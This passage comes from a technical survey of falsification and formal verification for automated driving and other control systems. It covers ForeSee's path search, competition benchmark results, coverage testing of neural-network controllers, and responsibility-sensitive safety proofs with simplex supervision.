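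The score has the correct sign whichever path the program chooses. For "and", if any part other than the chosen one is false, the whole formula is false, and −∞ correctly shows a violation. If all the other parts are true, the formula is true exactly when the chosen part is, so the chosen part's score has the correct sign for the whole formula. The argument for "or" is symmetric, and the remaining operators preserve the sign as usual. Applying this reasoning step by step, starting from the single comparisons, proves the claim for the whole formula. As with ordinary robustness, a score of exactly zero does not show whether the formula is true or false.

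The path strongly affects how useful the score is, though not whether it is correct. The group's example is a requirement that the gear always stay below 6 and the speed below 130 km/h, on a car that has no sixth gear. In fourth gear, the gear margin is 6 − 4 = 2. As the car accelerates from 100 to 120 km/h, the speed margin falls from 30 to 10, but ordinary robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so it stays at 2 and would start to fall only above 128 km/h.

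QB-Robustness falls from 30 to 10 over the same acceleration when the path leads to speed, so hill climbing can follow the decrease. If the path leads to gear instead, the score stays at 2 until the car reaches 130 and then jumps to −∞, which gives hill climbing no guidance. The program therefore has to find a good path as well as a good input.

ForeSee finds the path with Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch now stands for a part of the formula instead of a region of inputs, and a path from the root to a leaf determines which score to use. The inputs can take any allowed value on every path.

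When the search reaches a leaf, a playout runs CMA-ES on the score for that path. If the search returns to the same leaf, CMA-ES continues from where it stopped. The reward is again the relative drop in robustness, from the highest value so far to the lowest. In the gear example, the reward is 0.6 for a playout that lowers the speed score from 30 to 12, and zero for a playout on the gear path, where the score stays at 2, so the search then spends most of its time on speed.

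This tree is much smaller than the one over inputs because it has only one leaf for each comparison in the formula. The computation needed to try every path grows linearly with the number of comparisons.

QB-Robustness covers "always" and "eventually" but not the general "until" operator, as in "the warning light stays on until the driver brakes". The group could still express all the requirements of the falsification competition at the time.

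### The ForeSee experiments

The group compared ForeSee with Breach on 30 requirements: 22 for the transmission, 6 for the fuel controller and 2 for a free-floating robot. Each tool ran 30 times per requirement, for up to 900 seconds per run, again with CMA-ES. ForeSee had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30, and the improvement was large on 15 of these. On four of them, Breach succeeded at most twice in 30 runs and ForeSee at least 29 times. One of the four was a version of the gear example, and another set a different limit for each of three time intervals, which the bandit method could not have handled.

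Breach did slightly better on three requirements and much better on a fourth, AT14. AT14 joins its parts only with "or", so a falsifying input has to break every part at the same time, and all of them are hard to break. No single path guides the search well, so the time ForeSee spends comparing paths is wasted. ForeSee's score probably adds to the difficulty, because it is +∞ whenever any of the other parts is still true. Ordinary robustness at least changes when the part with the largest margin gets closer to failing.

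The experiment did not include the 2019 bandit method. On a formula with two parts, ForeSee's tree has only two leaves and works much like that method, so any advantage over it should come from longer formulas.

The group also tested both tools on rescaled signals, multiplying one signal in each of six of the requirements by various powers of ten. ForeSee's success rate was largely unaffected. Breach's success rate varied widely, and on two requirements Breach nearly always succeeded at the smallest scale but never at the two largest. For a speed limit of 135 combined with an engine limit of 4,780 rpm, multiplying speed by 100 brought both signals into the thousands and gave Breach its worst result, in line with the 2019 finding.

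The balance between exploring paths and exploiting good ones made some difference to ForeSee's results. With no exploration, ForeSee had its lowest success rate on the requirement with three time intervals, where it needed to find the right path. With the strongest exploration setting, it did worst on an easier requirement, where trying many paths hurt more than it helped.

### Comparison with newer tools

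These experiments compared ForeSee only with Breach using CMA-ES, and later tools have set a higher standard. Four transmission requirements in the ARCH competition are a natural test for ForeSee because they combine engine rpm and vehicle speed. One requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Two others change the speed limit to 50 for the first 8 seconds and 65 for the first 20, and the last requires all three.

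The table gives the average number of simulations needed to find a counterexample when teams could choose the shape of the input signals. Every tool found one in all ten runs. The ForeSee results come from the 2025 and 2026 reports by Khandait and colleagues.

| Speed limit | Random | ForeSee, 2025 | ForeSee, 2026 | CRLFal, 2026 | FReaK, 2025 | LLM-Falsifier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 for 4 s | 74 | 57 | 108 | 34 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
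| 50 for 8 s | 251 | 172 | 252 | 53 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 65 for 20 s | 185 | 108 | 149 | 35 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| All three rules | 59 | 134 | 163 | 43 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

ForeSee was not clearly better than random inputs here. The ForeSee team described the same settings in both years, so the gap between its two columns suggests how much chance affects an average of ten runs. On the combined requirement, ForeSee was slower than random inputs both times. Breaking any one of the three rules violates this requirement, so random inputs can do it easily, while ForeSee has six comparisons and therefore six paths to choose from.

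ForeSee may also finish before its tree search can compare all the paths. According to Khandait and colleagues, a playout lasts ten generations of CMA-ES. If each generation has about ten inputs, as in the 2019 experiments, one playout takes about 100 simulations. Averages between 57 and 252 simulations would then mean that many runs ended during the first few playouts.

FReaK, the strongest tool in 2025, gets much more from each simulation. It fits a simpler, linear model to the behaviour it has recorded and uses a solver to find the input with the lowest robustness on that model. It then tries that input on the real model and, if the requirement still holds, improves the linear model and repeats. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

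The language-model tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues uses ordinary robustness, with its minimum and maximum, but needed even fewer simulations. The language model can draw on knowledge of how cars behave. Its input also includes recorded output values, so it can detect that the car has slowed down even when the score has not changed.

ForeSee did better in the competition on a problem that had nothing to do with differing units. This was the levitating magnet with a looser tolerance, which makes the requirement harder to violate. ForeSee succeeded in 8 of 10 runs in 2025 and 9 of 10 in 2026, while random inputs never succeeded. LLM-Falsifier also failed every time, but it had only 100 simulations per run, and ForeSee's successful runs in 2025 took 238 on average. FReaK succeeded in all ten runs in 2025 and needed about 31 simulations.

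## Testing driving and AI controllers, and what proof adds (from 2020)

A neural network controls the levitating magnet in the ARCH competition, and engineers increasingly use such networks for complex tasks like automated driving. At each time step, the network reads the machine's state and the outside inputs, then outputs a command. Falsification can treat it as a black box like any other controller, but the usual search algorithms have had limited success with such networks. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), several of Hasuo's collaborators, without Hasuo, ran four falsification algorithms on AI-controlled systems, and the algorithms failed on several of the systems.

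### Coverage of a neural network over time

Robustness depends only on the system's output, so it doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour the search has explored. *FalsifAI* (2023), which Hasuo co-wrote with Zhang, Lyu and others, addresses this with coverage, a software-testing measure of how much of a program the tests have run. If a program prints one message for positive sums and another for all others, tests that use only positive sums never run the code that prints the second message. For a neural network, coverage is the share of its neurons (its small computing units) that the tests have activated.

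A controller's network runs many times during one drive, so Zhang and colleagues define eight measures that take time into account.

| Measure | A neuron counts as covered if its output at some point |
|---|---|
| Instant neuron coverage | exceeds a threshold |
| Instant top-k coverage | is among the k highest |
| Timed neuron coverage | stays above the threshold for a minimum time |
| Timed top-k coverage | stays among the k highest for a minimum time |
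| Positive or negative differential coverage (two measures) | rises or falls by a minimum amount within an interval |
| Monotonic increase or decrease coverage (two measures) | keeps rising or keeps falling during an interval |

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that the search has two loops. The outer loop takes an input from a queue, and the inner loop looks for similar inputs with lower robustness. If the inner loop finds no counterexample, inputs that increased coverage join the queue for later search. Suppose two inputs both bring a car to within 8 metres of breaking its distance rule, but only one keeps certain neurons active for longer than any earlier test did. Both inputs have the same robustness, but FalsifAI continues with the one that produced new behaviour.

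The experiments covered 18 networks, six requirements and more than 12,000 runs. Only one of the three systems was a driving system, an adaptive cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. The others were an engine fuel controller and a power converter. FalsifAI clearly outperformed two established falsification methods, but it did not always beat a version of itself that measured coverage of the input space instead of the neurons. So part of the gain probably comes from trying more varied inputs, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

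*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) criticizes earlier methods that use a controller's internal information because the tester needs access to the controller. A manufacturer that buys its controller from a supplier may not have that access.

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that falsification studies of autonomous systems typically use very simple scenarios, such as cruise control, where the input is a single quantity like the position of the leading car. A tester can vary that quantity freely, but not camera images, because what the camera sees depends on where the car has driven. They instead search over environments, such as arrangements of obstacles, and let the simulator generate the sensor data. In tests on a car with a neural-network controller that had to avoid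 obstacles, their method performed better than the alternatives.

### Coverage is not a guarantee

Zhang, Ernst and colleagues left coverage guarantees to future work when they introduced their tree search in 2018. Neuron coverage doesn't provide such guarantees either. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, each either active or inactive. If one drive activates half of them and another activates the rest, instant neuron coverage reaches 100 per cent. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, and a counterexample may require one that neither drive produced.

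Low coverage is more informative, because it shows what the tests have missed. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planning code in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and measured how much of it their tests ran. They extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations from the code and combined those they could test with movements of other vehicles. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the resulting problems disappeared. The tests ran 84 per cent of the functions in the code but covered only 63 per cent of the decisions.

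Some falsification research seeks probabilistic guarantees that no counterexample exists. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024), which Hasuo co-wrote, cites two such studies.

### Collisions that a car could have avoided

When the search also controls the surrounding traffic, it can find collisions that reveal no fault in the tested car. For example, it can make another car swerve into the tested car's side from half a metre away, when no controller could respond in time.

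In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Calò, Arcaini and colleagues therefore searched for avoidable collisions. Hasuo was not an author, although two of the five authors worked at his institute. They tested an industrial partner's path planner, the program that chooses the car's path. The planner penalizes undesirable features of a path, such as excessive acceleration or danger, and weights determine how much each penalty counts. They define a collision as avoidable if different weights would have prevented it in the same traffic.

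They compared a sequential search, which first finds a collision and then looks for weights that prevent it, with a combined search, which looks for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, even in cases where the sequential search found none. The sequential search tends to find collisions so severe that no weights can prevent them.

Weights that prevent one collision may not prevent another. According to a poster from the National Institute of Informatics (2020), the team later searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once while staying as close as possible to the original weights.

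In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Tran, Riviere and colleagues criticize the definition for assuming that the planner only needs better weights. If the planner's logic is faulty, or the car fails to detect an obstacle, changing the weights may not prevent the collision, and the definition would then wrongly excuse it. The definition also applies only to planners that have such weights.

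They use a careful human driver as the standard instead. In this model, from the Japanese car industry, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a hazard after noticing it and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes. If that driver would have avoided the collision, the tested system should have avoided it too. The modelled driver only brakes, so some collisions that a swerve would have prevented may still count as unavoidable.

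Tran and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system in commercial use, with oncoming cars that made U-turns or swerved around an obstacle. Autoware caused collisions that the careful driver would have avoided, and so did six driving systems based on machine learning.

### A proved rule for following another car

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of rules that prevent a collision as long as other road users behave responsibly. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, introduced it in 2017. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes an RSS rule as a condition that the car can check at any moment, paired with a proper response. The proper response is a way of driving that is guaranteed to be safe if the car starts it while the condition is true.

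Take two cars in a single lane. The rear car has speed v_r and the front car has speed v_f. The condition requires the gap between them to be greater than zero and greater than

v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B).

Here ρ is the longest time the rear car may take to respond, a is its maximum acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. The proper response is to brake at rate b after a delay of at most ρ.

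Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car covers up to 6.1 metres before it starts to brake and another 53.0 metres while braking. The front car needs 25.0 metres to stop. The gap must therefore exceed 6.1 + 53.0 − 25.0 = 34.1 metres.

The proof begins with the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car accelerates for the full 0.3 seconds before braking. Because the front car always brakes harder, the rear car's speed relative to it can only increase until the front car stops. If the rear car starts slower, the gap may grow at first, but once it begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the condition ensures that it is positive at both times.

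This argument holds only if b is smaller than B. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, the gap could shrink and then grow again, with a collision in between. The proof also assumes that the measured speeds and positions are correct, that the rear car's brakes achieve 4 m/s² and that nothing stops the front car faster than its own brakes could. Hasuo's example of an excluded event is a comet hitting the front car, but a crash into a stationary lorry is more likely.

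Other scenarios need assumptions about how people drive. A car surrounded by others cannot avoid a collision if they all close in on it, so RSS assumes that other drivers follow principles such as not cutting in recklessly. Hasuo therefore considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, but the principles help to determine who is liable when an accident happens.

### Reaching a goal safely

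A car that needs to pull over could brake and stop safely in its own lane without ever reaching the shoulder. Hasuo's group extended RSS to cases where the car must also reach a goal, and called the extension goal-aware RSS. In its main example, a car has to stop at a chosen place on the shoulder while keeping the RSS distance from other vehicles. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the same example.

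The proofs use a logic called dFHL. As the group explains in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), its statements have the form

[P] α [Q] : S.

This means that if P is true when the manoeuvre α begins, then α ends with Q true, and S is true throughout. For a car, S is the absence of collisions and Q is the goal. If one manoeuvre ends in the condition that the next one needs, the logic allows their proofs to be combined into one.

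The group splits the pull-over manoeuvre into steps, such as changing to lane 2, changing to lane 3 and stopping, then works backwards from the goal. For example, if the car brakes at 4 m/s² and enters the shoulder at 10 m/s, it must enter at least 12.5 metres before the stopping place. This requirement becomes part of the goal of the preceding lane change, which in turn places requirements on the step before it. The result is a condition that the car can check before it starts to pull over.

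In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), the group also applied the logic to intersections.

### Supervising an unproved controller

A modern driving system is too complex to prove safe as a whole, partly because it contains machine learning. Hasuo's suggested workaround is the simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- The advanced controller normally drives the car. It can be a black box, such as a neural network.
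- The baseline controller is simple and carries out the proper responses.
- The decision module checks the RSS conditions and chooses which controller drives.

In the car-following example, the advanced controller drives while the gap is well above 34.1 metres. As the gap approaches that limit, the decision module switches control to the baseline controller, which brakes. Once the gap is large enough again, the advanced controller can take over.

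Hasuo proves that a car cannot collide if, at every moment, it either satisfies the condition of some proved rule or is carrying out a proper response that began while the condition was true. The proof depends only on the decision module and the baseline controller, so it holds whatever mistakes the advanced controller makes. When no rule covers a situation, the advanced controller drives without a guarantee.

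Tran and colleagues gave Autoware a safety shield, which checks its control commands while it drives, and found that this substantially improved safety. The experiment provides some support for supervision in general, but it did not test Hasuo's proofs.

### What can go wrong with proofs and tests

A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but those assumptions can fail on a real road. If a sensor reports a gap of 36 metres when the real gap is 33, the car appears to satisfy the 34.1-metre condition but does not. Hasuo lists such errors among the open problems and has co-written work on making controllers tolerate them. For example, if the error never exceeds 3 metres, the controller can require a measured gap of at least 37.1 metres. But it is difficult to find a reliable limit for the errors of a neural network that recognizes objects.

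Hasuo acknowledges other weaknesses too. Each driving scenario needs its own rule, and there are a huge number of scenarios. He replies that a proved rule can be used for decades, so the collection can only grow. That is true of the mathematics, but a rule that assumes braking at 4 m/s² does not guarantee safety on ice that allows only 2 m/s². The rules may also make a car drive too cautiously, though he says that allowing swerves as well as braking would make them less strict. People can also make mistakes in proofs written by hand, which proof software could catch.

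Testing has a different problem, because its counterexamples come from a simulated model and the real car may behave differently. In *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that most studies use simulators because road tests are expensive, and they identify the gap between simulated and real-world testing as an important research topic. Simulators can also omit some situations. Kim and colleagues could not test some of Apollo's transitions because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary information.

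Sato and colleagues explain why the car industry nevertheless relies on testing. They write that full proof seems feasible in aerospace, but that carmakers have to deal with short product cycles, tight budgets and black-box parts from suppliers.

The two approaches could complement each other in the same car, although this is an inference and not a plan that Hasuo sets out. Proof would cover the supervisor, while falsification would test the advanced controller, especially in situations without a proved rule. Falsification could also test the proof's assumptions. For example, the assumption that the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more within 0.3 seconds of the command can be written in STL, and falsification could then search a detailed model for a road surface or brake temperature that violates it.

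### Driving scenarios as formulas

RSS has already been used in testing. ISO 34502, an international standard for evaluating automated driving, describes dangerous traffic situations in words and pictures. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, including Hasuo, 2024) translates 24 of them into STL. These scenarios combine three types of road section, two behaviours of the tested car (keeping or changing its lane) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, approaching too fast from behind or driving too slowly in front).

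In every formula, danger means that two vehicles are closer than the RSS distance, both lengthways and sideways, for a minimum time. For a cut-in, the other vehicle must start in a different lane, danger must occur later, and the other vehicle must be ahead of the car in the car's lane at that moment or shortly afterwards. Each scenario must also begin with a short period without danger. Without this condition, most of the formulas were trivially true for some recordings, such as those that started with the vehicles already too close.

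Software can use these formulas to find the scenarios in recorded traffic, and falsification tools can use them as search targets. Reimann and colleagues tried them on drone recordings of German motorways, in which 99,656 pairs of vehicles came closer than the RSS distance. They selected the cases in which danger followed a safe period and checked seven of the scenarios. Formulas that followed the standard strictly missed a significant number of cases, partly because they count a vehicle as "accelerating" only if it is faster than the tested car. Broader formulas detected over 96 per cent of cases.

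That figure means the scenarios cover nearly all the danger that RSS identifies in these recordings. The same RSS definition was used to select the cases, so the figure doesn't test whether RSS identifies danger correctly. The recordings also contained no merging or exit zones, so 16 of the 24 scenarios remained untested.

RSS could also guide a search. Hasuo describes a safety score equal to the margin by which a car satisfies an RSS condition. In the earlier example, a gap of 40 metres gives a score of 5.9. This score is essentially the robustness of the requirement "always keep the RSS distance", so a tester could use hill climbing to try to lower it.

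### Checking the formulas themselves

A test or proof is of little use if the formula doesn't express what its author meant. Hasuo's group checks a formula by generating example drives that satisfy it and animating them. When they tried a near-collision formula without enough constraints, they got drives in which one car instantly jumped past the other.

Falsification tools can generate such examples, but they often struggled with the complicated ISO formulas even when the model of the cars was simple. Sato and colleagues therefore turned the task into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their tool, STLts, divides the drive into a limited number of time intervals. For each interval, variables represent the cars' positions and speeds and whether each part of the formula is true. A standard solver looks for values that satisfy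 all the constraints.

The solver also chooses when the intervals begin and end. Earlier methods of this kind used fixed-length intervals, so a 10-second drive with 0.1-second steps needed 100 intervals, even if only a few things changed. According to Sato and colleagues, theirs was the only tool in their experiments fast enough for engineers to use interactively.

The same method can check whether a model always satisfies a requirement, a task known as model checking. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is a drive that violates the requirement. If it finds none, this rules out all counterexamples that fit into the chosen number of intervals and violate the requirement by at least a small margin, although approximations in the model can introduce errors. An unsuccessful falsification run rules out only the inputs it tried. However, the method needs the model's equations in a suitable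 form, so it cannot replace falsification for a black box.
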